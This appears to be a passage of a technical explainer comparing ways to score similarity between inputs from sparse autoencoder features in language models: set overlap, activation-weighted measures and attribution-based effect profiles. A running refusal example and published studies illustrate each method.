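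The earlier study also shows why a raw score means little without such a comparison. In the smallest model, the two script versions of a sentence scored 0.50, while unrelated sentences in different scripts scored about 0.42. In the largest model, the scores were 0.65 and about 0.21. The score for the same sentence in two scripts rose by only 0.15, but the gap between it and the score for unrelated sentences grew from about 0.08 to about 0.44.

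Anthropic found a similar effect of scale in its own models. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The researchers used paragraphs on many subjects, with French and Chinese translations. For each one, they collected every feature that fired anywhere in the text, then computed the Jaccard index for each pair of languages at each layer. Collecting features over a whole paragraph inflates overlap, but they computed the same index for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Sharing was highest in the middle layers and low at both ends. The larger model's advantage was especially large when English or French was paired with Chinese, which uses a different script. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce part of what the layers compute instead of their activations,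 so the agreement with Karne's results does not depend on one type of dictionary.

### When features miss the same meaning

Overlap can also fall because features fire less reliably in some languages. In a follow-up, Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically generated labels described content, such as "diseases and conditions". Karne then counted how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence. At layer 16, they failed to fire on 14.8% of English paraphrases and 21.0% of Serbian versions. At layer 53, the rates were 7.3% and 30.1%.

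The alphabet mattered too, but only deeper in the model. The miss rates for the two Serbian scripts were almost equal at layer 16. At layer 53, they were 25.6% for Latin and 34.6% for Cyrillic, even though the sentences were identical apart from the letters. Karne suggests training data as the explanation, but the study did not test this. In a large public web crawl, English is the main language of 40% to 45% of pages, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%, and Serbian speakers use the Latin alphabet more online. The selection of features does not favor either Serbian script, but it does favor English and Russian, so Karne treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound.

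The Jaccard index falls to 0.93 if 7% of an input's features drop out and nothing replaces them, and to 0.70 if 30% drop out. A Serbian translation can therefore score lower than an English paraphrase even when both preserve the meaning equally well. For someone grouping texts by meaning, the lower score is an error to correct, for example by comparing each score with typical scores for the same pair of languages. For the developer in the safety example, it may be a real warning. If a feature that leads to refusal is among those that fail to activate in Serbian, the model may not refuse a request in Serbian that it refused in English.

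### Human categories and typical examples

Because people can label many SAE features, set overlap might match human ideas of similarity better than raw activations do. Bolik and colleagues tested this in the comparison of word clusters with human categories described earlier. They clustered words from classic psychology experiments both by the Jaccard index of their active sets and by the cosine similarity of their raw activation vectors, which measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction.

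This table gives the agreement with the human categories (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) at each method's best layer. The Jaccard index results are also from the best SAE available for each model.

| Model | Cosine similarity of raw activations | Jaccard index, best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 |
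| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.218 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

Even with this advantage, set overlap did better in only three of the eight models. Of the 35 SAEs tested, four beat the raw activations, all of them high-L0 SAEs for the larger Gemma models. So a developer who only wants to sort inputs into familiar categories gains no accuracy by switching to set overlap, and may lose a lot of it with a poorly suited SAE.

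Bolik and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect how typical a member is of its category. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. They ranked the members of each category by similarity to the category word and compared the rankings with human ratings. The correlations varied around zero from category to category. They were also weak for raw activations, so the SAE is not the only cause. The Jaccard rankings agreed much better, though not perfectly, with rankings from the raw activations at the same layer. Set overlap thus seems to follow similarity in the model's raw activations more closely than human judgments of similarity. This is not a problem when the question is about the model, but it means that people can't judge a score by whether it looks right to them.

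### Adding words around the same content

Set overlap is easiest to interpret if combining concepts combines their features, so that "yellow shovel" activates the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues first tested whether an SAE can behave this way. They trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known directions, then compared the set of features active for a pair of concepts with the union of the sets active for each concept alone. When the SAE was wide enough, the Jaccard index of the two sets was typically between 0.8 and 1.0.

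In real models, by contrast, the noun typically lost 20% to 60% of its active features in the adjective experiment described earlier, which covered 200 sequences of up to five adjectives. The first adjective usually caused the largest change, and adding four more raised the loss by roughly 20 percentage points. Losses were smaller in early layers and approached 50% in deep layers after a single adjective.

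If a noun loses 40% of its features and gains an equal number of new ones, the Jaccard index between the two versions is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. The overlap coefficient is also reduced, to 0.60, because the more detailed description no longer has all the features of the shorter one. A low score between a short request and a more detailed version of it is therefore weak evidence that the model treats them as different kinds of request.

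Bolik and colleagues tested two possible causes of the losses. The first was interference. Feature directions are not fully independent, so adding one concept can push another feature below its threshold. They simulated this by adding random feature directions to the activations. In the Gemma models, this produced losses of a similar size in some early and middle layers but did not reproduce the increase with depth. The second was that a specific feature replaces a general one. SAEs designed to reduce that problem showed much the same losses as the others. The cause is still unknown, and the experiment covers only adjectives, so paraphrases or longer additions may have different effects.

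Text unrelated to the request can also change which features are active. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* altered 1,000 prompts in six ways and compared activations at the end of a phrase that stayed the same, using 27 SAEs from eight models. Added context and formatting changed the active set more than word substitutions or extra punctuation did, even though a word substitution can change what a sentence claims. For example, replacing Maya with Olivia in "Maya bought two tickets for the jazz concert" changes the claim, while putting an irrelevant sentence in front of it does not. In the Pythia models, blocking attention to the added context reduced the change in feature activations to less than 10% of its original size, so most of the change came from attention to that context.

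If a developer compares a bare test question with a real conversation, the score will be lower partly because the conversation includes other text around the request. Placing both requests in the same surrounding text isolates the effect of the requests themselves.

### What set overlap leaves out and what it offers

Set overlap ignores how strongly features activate and how similar they are to each other. If two inputs activate different features with nearly the same direction, those features count as a complete mismatch.

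This comparison also gives the same score whether a shared feature makes an answer more likely, makes it less likely or has no effect on it. When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active each time. Of the 27 features Anthropic had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified diagram of the computation for all three. Counting active features would therefore have overstated how many of the influential features the prompts shared.

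The score does not depend on the scale of the activations if a feature counts as active whenever its activation is above zero. Doubling every activation in one profile, for example, leaves its active set unchanged. One very strong feature, such as feature 1 in the running example, also cannot dominate the score.

Comparing active features also produces a list of shared features that a person can read. Questions A and C share features 1, 2 and 6. A developer who knows that feature 6 leads to refusal learns more from this list than from the Jaccard index of 0.38, which suggests that the questions have little in common. Listing the features that only one input activates is just as useful, because a new feature on an untested input may change the model's behavior.

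The labels on such a list need checking. Karne inspected 60 cases from *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* in which a feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence but not the Serbian one. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the feature had fired in English and Russian for a reason its label did not describe. Before relying on a shared feature called "refusal", a developer should look at which words activate it in both inputs.

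## Comparing how strongly features are active

To let strong features count for more than weak ones, researchers compare the activation values themselves instead of the active sets. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations of feature i on the two inputs, the usual measures are

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}} \qquad\qquad \text{weighted Jaccard} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

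Weighted Jaccard and cosine similarity both run from 0 to 1 because SAE activations are never negative. If every activation is 0 or 1, weighted Jaccard becomes the ordinary Jaccard index, and cosine becomes the number of shared active features divided by the square root of the product of the number of active features in each set.

Weighted Jaccard similarity depends on the overall scale of the activations, while cosine similarity does not. Doubling every activation in a profile leaves its cosine similarity with any other profile unchanged, but the weighted Jaccard similarity between the original and doubled profiles is only 0.5.

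### How one strong feature decides the score

In the running example, A is a harmful question about household cleaners, B is a harmless one about the same cleaners, and C is a harmful one about burglary. The cosine is 0.981 between A and B, and 0.983 between A and C. Cosine multiplies each feature's activations in the two profiles, so a feature at 40 in both contributes 64 times as much to the numerator as a feature at 5 in both. The always-on feature 1 contributes 1,600 of the 1,658 in the numerator for A and B, and 1,520 of the 1,587 for A and C. If A and B shared no other active features, their cosine would still be 1,600/1,690, or 0.95.

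A has a higher cosine similarity to C than to B, as the developer wants, but the difference of only 0.002 is not meaningful. Lowering feature 7 in B from 6 to 5 raises the cosine similarity of A and B to 0.984, which makes A closer to B than to C.

Weighted Jaccard adds activations instead of multiplying them, so a feature at 40 counts only 8 times as much as one at 5. The score is 53/67 = 0.79 for A and B, and 49/68 = 0.72 for A and C. The gap is larger, but feature 1 still makes up two thirds of the total activation in each profile and keeps both scores high.

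Centering, a common adjustment to cosine, can mean two things. One is Pearson correlation, which subtracts each profile's own mean from all of its entries before taking the cosine. On the example's ten features, it gives 0.976 and 0.978. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, nearly all of them zero, the mean is so small that Pearson correlation and cosine agree to three decimal places.

The other kind of centering subtracts each feature's average over a reference corpus. If feature 1 averages 39, feature 2 averages 2.4, and the rest average close to zero, the cosine after centering is 0.55 for A and B and 0.58 for A and C. Centering removes most of feature 1's influence, much as dropping the feature would. It also changes what the score measures, because two inputs now gain similarity when both lack a feature that usually fires.

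### Transforming the activations

Researchers can also shrink large activations before comparing profiles. The table shows the square root, the natural logarithm of one plus the activation, and division by each feature's typical activation. The typical activation here is the feature's average when it is on, assumed to be 40 for feature 1, 6 for feature 2 and 4 for the others.

| Activations | Cosine, A and B | Cosine, A and C | Weighted Jaccard, A and B | Weighted Jaccard, A and C |
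|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.981 | 0.983 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Square root | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Logarithm | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Divided by typical activation | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The square root and the logarithm move the scores toward those from set overlap, which also put A closer to B. This would suit someone sorting the questions by subject but not the developer.

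Another drawback of the logarithm is that its effect depends on the units. Activations in the example run up to 40, but the Gemma-3-27B thresholds mentioned earlier ranged from 201 to 5,198. Taking logarithms shrinks that 26-fold range to a factor of 1.6, so the result is close to comparing only the sets of active features. The square root avoids this problem when used with cosine, because multiplying all activations by a constant doesn't change the similarity.

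Dividing each activation by the feature's typical activation shows how strong it is relative to that feature's usual level. With cosine similarity, this puts A closer to C than to B, mainly because the refusal feature is at 5 in both A and C and typically reaches only 4. If it typically reached 8, A would be closer to B (0.73) than to C (0.60). The typical values therefore need to come from a large sample, because a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 is active only about 100 times in 10 million tokens.

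### Why activations of different features are not on one scale

Adding up activations from different features assumes that a 5 on one means the same as a 5 on another. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The length of a feature's decoder direction affects how its activations compare with those of other features. A feature with an activation of 3 and a direction of length 2 adds as much to the reconstruction as a feature with an activation of 6 and a direction of length 1, but cosine on the profiles gives the second feature four times the weight. Suvorikova and colleagues correct for this by scaling every direction to length 1 and multiplying the activation by the old length, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Many SAEs already have directions of length 1, but researchers should check before comparing raw values.

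In JumpReLU SAEs, thresholds also differ between features. Given the thresholds reported in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, the feature with the highest threshold counts about 235 times as much in a cosine as one with the median threshold when both are barely active. Dividing each feature's activation by its typical value corrects for differences in decoder length and largely corrects for differences in thresholds.

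Comparing raw feature activations does not correct for the length, or norm, of the model's activation vector. An SAE encoder computes an inner product, which grows both when the vector points more directly along a feature's encoder row and when the vector is longer. In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue that the effect of length is misleading in most modern language models, because these models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. Two vectors that differ only in length therefore give the next layer nearly the same input but produce very different SAE activations.

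To test how much length matters, they swapped either the directions or the lengths of activation vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's predictions 219 times as much as swapping lengths. They then trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B in which a learned parameter set how strongly the encoder's score depends on length, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the usual inner product). The learned value was about 0.26 when all features shared one parameter. When each feature had its own, the average was about 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

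The new SAEs reconstructed activations as well as a standard one, and their features were more useful. Across eight text classification tasks, their best single feature had an average accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the standard SAE. Many of the standard SAE's features had no counterpart in the new dictionary. These features fired 22 times as much on the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors as on the quarter with the shortest. Two inputs can share such features just because both have long activation vectors at the chosen token.

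Cosine similarity between profiles ignores overall scale, but it removes only part of this effect. Lengthening the activation vector does not multiply all feature activations by the same factor, because the encoder also adds a constant to each one. Suppose three features have inner products of 10, 3 and 1.5 with the vector, and the constant is −2 for each. A ReLU SAE gives activations of 8, 1 and 0. If the vector doubles in length, they become 18, 4 and 1. The vector's direction is the same, but the two profiles have a cosine similarity of 0.99, a Jaccard index of 0.67 and a weighted Jaccard index of 0.39.

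Weighted Jaccard is therefore a poor choice when the norms of activation vectors vary a lot between inputs. Researchers can measure this effect by multiplying one input's activation vector by, say, 1.5, encoding the scaled vector, and computing the weighted Jaccard similarity between its feature activations and the original's.

### Near-duplicate and split features

Like set overlap, cosine similarity on profiles treats each feature as unrelated to the others. Suppose A activates only one feature and B activates only a near-duplicate, whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the first. The profiles share no features, so their cosine similarity is 0, even though the vectors the SAE decodes from them have a cosine similarity of 0.9.

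To correct for this, we include the inner products of the decoder directions dᵢ:

$$\text{corrected cosine} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} b_i b_j \langle d_i, d_j\rangle}}$$

If all directions have length 1 and are at right angles, only the terms with i = j remain and the formula becomes the ordinary cosine. Otherwise, the additional terms make activations of similar features count toward the similarity. Suvorikova and colleagues use the same terms to show that the squared length of a reconstruction is not just the sum of its squared activations. The corrected cosine equals the ordinary cosine of the two decoded vectors without the constant b_dec, so it isn't necessary to compute every inner product.

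If two inputs share an unrelated feature at strength 4 and each activates a different near-duplicate at strength 3, the ordinary cosine is 16/25, or 0.64. The corrected cosine is (16 + 0.9 × 9)/25, or 0.96.

Near-duplicates can arise when an SAE splits a general concept among several features. Suvorikova and colleagues analyze an idealized case in which these parts share one direction but activate on separate groups of inputs. If a concept has four equally common parts, two random inputs that contain it activate the same part only a quarter of the time. Counting only this concept, the ordinary cosine between the two inputs is 1 when they activate the same part and 0 otherwise, while the corrected cosine is always 1.

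A related problem is absorption, in which a general feature turns off wherever a more specific one fires, and the specific feature's direction represents both. Suppose one input activates only a general "tennis" feature, and another activates only a "tennis racket" feature that has absorbed it. The ordinary cosine between their activations is 0. If the racket direction is an equal mixture of the general tennis direction and a direction perpendicular to it, the corrected cosine is 0.71.

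*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) also describes a soft form, found in SAEs trained on images, in which the general feature stays on but gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. This doesn't affect set overlap as long as the general feature remains active, but cosine and weighted Jaccard both count the weaker activation as a difference in how strongly the general concept is present.

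The corrected cosine is harder to interpret. The numerator of the ordinary cosine has one term per shared feature, so a researcher can list the features that produced the score. For two inputs with 22 active features each, the corrected numerator has 484 terms, one for each pair of features, and some may be negative. The corrected cosine is also close to the cosine of the model's original activation vectors, apart from the effects of b_dec and the SAE's reconstruction error, so a researcher who wants only the score has little need for an SAE.

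Small overlaps between feature directions can also add up. Suppose two inputs each activate 22 features at equal strength, with none in common, and every pair of directions has an inner product of 0.05. The corrected cosine is then 0.54. Real inner products have mixed signs and partly cancel, but the example shows why a corrected score needs its own baseline from unrelated pairs.

Matching features one by one gives a more readable comparison. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) do this for short lists of features instead of whole profiles. For each feature in one list, they find the feature in the other list whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to it, then average these highest similarities. In one comparison, they match the five features that best predict harmful responses with the five that best identify the language of the prompt.

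For Hindi in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the Jaccard index of the two lists was 0.090 and the average best cosine was 0.570. An index of 0.090 means that the lists shared less than one feature out of five, which can account for at most about 0.17 of the 0.570. Most of the similarity therefore came from different features with similar directions. This similarity also had practical consequences. Switching off the harm features in Hindi made Qwen and a Llama model produce noticeably less Hindi. It did not have this effect on a Gemma model, where the average best cosine at the chosen layer was only 0.041.

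Two features with similar directions may not be interchangeable, because they may never fire on the same input. A developer who gets a low ordinary score and then a high corrected one has reason to check which inputs activate the matched features.

### When one concept has many features

An SAE may also have many features for one concept and few for another, which gives the first concept more influence on the score. Jiang and colleagues tried to cluster Twitter posts by sentiment and by emotion, using the Jaccard index on active features, but could not recover the human labels with any selection of features they tried. They suggest one possible reason is that if an SAE has many more features for sadness than for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness from each other more than it separates sadness from surprise.

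For example, suppose every post activates the same four background features. Two sad posts each also activate four sadness features, with none in common, and a surprised post also activates the only surprise feature. Every active feature has an activation of 1.

| Measure | Two sad posts | A sad and a surprised post |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.50 | 0.63 |
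| Corrected cosine | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The Jaccard index and the ordinary cosine both score a sad post as more similar to the surprised post than to the other sad post, so using activation strength does not solve the problem. The corrected cosine reverses the order, but only assuming that any two sadness features have a decoder cosine of 0.5 and that all other pairs of decoder directions are at right angles. If the sadness features were also at right angles to each other, it would give the same scores as the ordinary cosine.

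Jiang and colleagues did not test their explanation, and it is probably incomplete, because general-purpose text embeddings, which have no features to count, also failed to match the labels. Only models trained for sentiment or emotion did well.

### The measures on the same pairs

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of all three measures on SAE features in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*. They trained SAEs on successive stages of a small language model, Pythia-410M, to see how features form. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the end of training, averaged the similarity over all pairs of these tokens, and subtracted the average for random tokens. They used cosine similarity in the main analysis and repeated it with the Jaccard index and weighted Jaccard.

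The overall trend was the same with each measure. Scores for single-word features were high from the start, and scores for features representing broader concepts rose gradually. This is reassuring for anyone studying such trends, but each score is an average over 300 pairs, and measures that agree on averages can still rank individual pairs differently, as they do for A, B and C.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the measures on individual pairs. They had five language models answer questions from four datasets twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning, and kept the cases where the two answers agreed. They compared the two profiles at the answer position using cosine, the Jaccard index and a one-directional measure they call recall. To calculate recall, they took the features active for the direct answer and divided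 their total activation after reasoning by their total activation without it.

Cosine gave the highest scores, followed by recall and then the Jaccard index, but scores from different measures are not directly comparable. Cosine exceeds the Jaccard index whenever the strongest features are shared and many weak ones are not. Recall exceeds 1 if the shared features are stronger after reasoning. Replacing each activation in its numerator with the smaller of the feature's two values would prevent this.

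Wang and colleagues also changed the SAE for Gemma 2 2B, reducing the average number of active features from 105 to 46. The Jaccard index was the most sensitive of the three measures to this change, as we would expect from one that counts features. Cosine scores correlated best with how much the shared features mattered to the answer, and Jaccard scores correlated worst, but all three correlations were weak or negligible.

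### When strength adds information

Strength matters most when two inputs activate the same features in different proportions. Suppose one message has activations of 5 for politeness and 1 for anger, and another has 1 for politeness and 5 for anger. Their Jaccard index is 1.0, the same as for identical activations, because it ignores strength. Cosine similarity and weighted Jaccard, which use strength, are 0.38 and 0.20.

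*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) reports a similar case in small neural networks without SAEs. It compares groups of inputs by the cosine distance between their average neuron activations, and by the Jaccard distance between collections of neuron groups derived from the network's activity, where 0 means identical for both distances. In a network whose neurons each respond to one thing, the cosine distance was 0.81 to 0.83 for neighboring groups of inputs and 1.0 for opposite ones, but the Jaccard distance was the same for every pair. In a network whose neurons respond to several things, the two distances ranked all six pairs identically. Whether comparing sets loses information therefore depends on the network, and researchers can check by computing both distances.

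How strongly features are active may also matter for sentiment. Sentiment was the only one of Naihin and Stambler's eight classification tasks on which the standard SAE did better, by 3.5 percentage points. They suggest that the length of the activation vector carries useful information there. Jiang and colleagues reduced activations to on or off before clustering, which discards most of that information and may have contributed to their failure on sentiment.

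For search, however, Jiang and colleagues kept the activation strengths. They ranked documents by a weighted sum of the activations of features relevant to a query, such as a particular tone or style of reasoning, and generally matched or beat other search methods. Ranking thousands of documents requires a graded score, because a short list of on/off values would produce many ties.

Comparing activation strengths also reduces the influence of barely active features. If such a feature drops from 0.2 to 0, the Jaccard index counts a full mismatch, while cosine similarity and weighted Jaccard hardly change. This helps mainly with ReLU SAEs.

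A strong activation does not necessarily have a strong effect. In question A, feature 6 has an activation of 5 and feature 3 has an activation of 4, but the developer cannot tell from these numbers that feature 6 makes the model refuse while feature 3 only reflects the topic.

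## Weighting features by their effect on the output

To find out which features make the model refuse question A, the developer has to change each feature and measure how the output changes. The results form an effect profile, which lists each feature's effect instead of its activation. Two inputs then count as similar if the same features strongly affect the output on both.

### Measuring one feature's effect

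The developer first needs an output measure, a single number for the behavior in question. A common choice is a difference between two logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. For refusals, this could be the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the start of the answer. Four steps then give the effect of feature i:

1. Run the model on the input and record the output measure m.
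2. Encode the activation vector x at the chosen layer to get the feature's activation aᵢ, and choose a replacement value aᵢ′.
3. Subtract (aᵢ − aᵢ′)dᵢ from x, where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction.
4. Run the remaining layers on the changed vector and record m again. The effect is the first value of m minus the second.

If m is 4.0 on question A and drops to 1.0 without feature 6, the effect of feature 6 is 3.0. A positive effect means the feature pushes the model toward refusing, and a negative effect means it pushes the model toward answering. Step 3 leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If the developer instead replaced x with an edited reconstruction, the measured change would also include the effect of removing the error.

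*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes three kinds of replacement value. The first is zero, which removes the feature completely. This is hard to justify for ordinary neurons but easier for SAE features, which are off by default. The second is the feature's mean over general text, which is close to zero for a rare feature and a more natural choice than zero for a feature that is always on. The third option, patching, takes the value from a second input that differs in one respect, such as "The managers" in place of "The manager" when m compares the logits of "are" and "is".

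Patching gives an effect of zero to any feature that is equally active on both inputs. If the developer takes the replacement values for A from B, the harmless question about the same cleaners, feature 3 has an effect of zero because its activation is 4 on both. This helps isolate what makes A harmful, but it hides features that both answers need.

A feature can also influence the output from an earlier token, so step 3 should apply to every token on which the feature fires. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that, in GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, about a third of the features selected for a task had a noticeable estimated effect that a predictor reading only the last token missed. Almost none of these features ever fired on the last token, so a last-token activation profile would leave them out.

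### Estimating all the effects at once

A 40-token question with 20 active features per token can have up to 800 different features at one layer, and measuring each feature's effect on the output directly takes a separate run. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced a faster way to find the SAE features that cause a behavior. The method estimates each feature's effect from activations and gradients, then discards features whose effects fall below a threshold. The paper also used feature effects to improve a classifier by removing features that a person judged irrelevant to its task.

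The gradient ∂m/∂aᵢ is the rate at which m changes as the feature's activation changes. Multiplying it by the size of the planned change gives the estimate, known as an attribution:

$$E_i \approx (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = (a_i - a_i')\;d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$$

With a replacement value of zero, the estimated effect is the activation times the gradient. On question A, feature 6 has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.6, so its estimated effect is 3.0. Feature 3 has an activation of 4 but a gradient of only 0.025, so its estimated effect is 0.1. One forward and one backward pass through the model produce ∇ₓm, which is enough to estimate the effects of all features at that layer.

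The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way from aᵢ to aᵢ′. Suppose m rises one for one with a feature's activation up to 2 and then stays flat. At an activation of 5 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although removing the feature would lower m by 2. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* gives this problem as the reason for using integrated gradients, which average the gradient over N points between the two values:

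$$IG_i = (a_i - a_i')\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\right|_{\,a' + \frac{k-1/2}{N}(a - a')}$$

With N = 5, the gradients in the example are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and 5 × 0.4 gives the correct effect of 2.

Integrated gradients take N forward and backward passes per feature if researchers move one feature at a time, and the result approaches the effect of removing that feature alone. Moving all the features together takes only N passes for the whole layer. The estimates then approximately add up to the effect of replacing all the features at once, so each estimate is a feature's share of that joint effect.

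The extra passes that integrated gradients needs seem worthwhile. Rai and colleagues built circuits from the 5% of a model's connections with the largest estimated effects, then scored how well each circuit reproduced the full model's behavior on the kind of data it came from. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than removing everything. With integrated gradients, all 69 scores were above 0.3 and the median was 0.90. With the one-step estimate, 17 of 59 scores were below 0.3, including four that were zero or negative.

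### Three scores for effect profiles

The first two scores are weighted Jaccard and cosine similarity, computed as for activation profiles but with effects in place of activations. Weighted Jaccard uses absolute effects, while cosine similarity uses signed effects and so can be negative. The third score is the ordinary Jaccard index of two sets of features, one for each input. Each set is the smallest that accounts for a stated share of that input's total absolute effect, such as 80%.

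This table adds invented absolute effects to the running example. Feature 7 pushes toward answering, features 1 and 10 have no effect, and the rest push toward refusing. A real always-on feature, however, can have the same large effect on every input.

| Feature | Input A | Input B | Input C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
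| 6 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

| Score | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index on active sets, for comparison | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Weighted Jaccard on absolute effects | 0.4/6.4 = 0.06 | 3.1/3.8 = 0.82 |
| Cosine on signed effects | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard index on sets holding 80% of the effect | 0/2 = 0 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Jaccard index on sets holding 99% of the effect | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2/7 = 0.29 |

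Weighted Jaccard and cosine both show that A is much closer to C than to B, which set overlap could not show. The four features that A and B share beyond the always-on one barely affect the model's output, while the refusal feature that A shares with C determines it.

Weighted Jaccard is more sensitive than cosine to smaller differences. Feature 8 has a tenth of feature 6's effect on C and no effect on A. This difference lowers weighted Jaccard noticeably but hardly changes cosine.

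Cosine works better than weighted Jaccard when effects differ in sign. If feature 6 made the model refuse on A but pushed it toward answering on C, cosine would be −0.99 and weighted Jaccard would still be 0.82. Researchers can correct this by entering a feature's positive and negative effects separately, which lowers weighted Jaccard to 0.01. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in grouping components by their effects. With standard clustering methods, 10% to 23% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. The paper's own method, which adds nothing to the similarity score for opposite effects, reduced this to 0.1% or less.

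Weighted Jaccard depends on scale, so halving every effect on C would lower its score with A from 0.82 to 0.43. Dividing each profile by its total absolute effect removes this dependence and gives 0.79 with or without the halving. The totals are still worth reporting, because after the division a profile of small effects can look the same as a profile of large ones.

### The danger of cutoffs

The third score gives opposite results at cutoffs of 80% and 99%, and researchers use both. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) keep the features that account for 80% of the effect, while Rai and colleagues keep the connections that account for 99%.

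At 80%, each set in the example contains a single feature, so the score can only be 0 or 1. At 90%, A needs feature 6 and any one of its four features tied at 0.1, and B needs feature 7 and any one of its four. The score is then 0.33 or 0, depending on how the software breaks ties. At 99%, A needs all five of its features, because feature 6 and three of the small ones reach only 97%. The four features with an effect of 0.1 then outnumber the one with an effect of 3.0, so the score measures shared topics again.

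Weighted Jaccard needs no cutoff and is the safer choice when the effects are available. Sets are easier to read and to compare with published results, but a researcher who uses them should report the score at several cutoffs.

### Evidence from real models

Effect profiles are worth computing only if activations alone don't identify the features that matter to the output. Guo and colleagues tested this in four models on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's language or adding small numbers. They used several methods to select up to ten features per task, then removed each set on new prompts and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. For every model and task, removing features chosen by estimated effect changed this probability more than removing features chosen by correlation, rank tests or the coefficients of a linear predictor. A more elaborate activation-based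 method did better than the simpler ones, and on average it beat effect-based selection in one of the four models.

They also removed features one at a time. When removal had any effect, the gradient estimate predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the linear predictor. The linear predictor scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that the elaborate activation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403.

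Guo and colleagues prove that no activation-based score can solve the problem in general. Suppose two features always fire together at the same strength, but only the second affects the output. The first tracks the output just as closely, but removing it leaves the output unchanged. Because the two features have identical activations on every natural prompt, only an intervention or a gradient can show which one matters. This evidence is indirect for similarity scores, since the study selected features and did not compare inputs.

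Rai and colleagues compared inputs using the effects of connections between a model's components rather than those of SAE features. They estimated every connection's effect on each example, kept each example's 99% set, and clustered the examples by these sets. When they mixed examples from several tasks, such as addition and completing a repeated sequence, every cluster in all three models contained examples of only one task.

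Variants of the same task were harder to separate. Clustering separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit worked on the other, although the researchers had specified the number of clusters. In the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more meaningful than random groups. Effect profiles therefore seem to detect clear differences in processing but miss subtle ones.

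In the same study, the Jaccard index on 99% sets produced tighter, better separated clusters, by silhouette score, than cosine or Euclidean distance on the full effects. This is weak evidence that such sets are better for judging individual pairs, because the silhouette score measures how distinct clusters are, not whether they are correct. Rai and colleagues also report similar results without the reduction to sets. They did not try weighted Jaccard. Their profiles had between about 10,000 and a million entries, so a few small effects could not change the score as much as they do in the running example.

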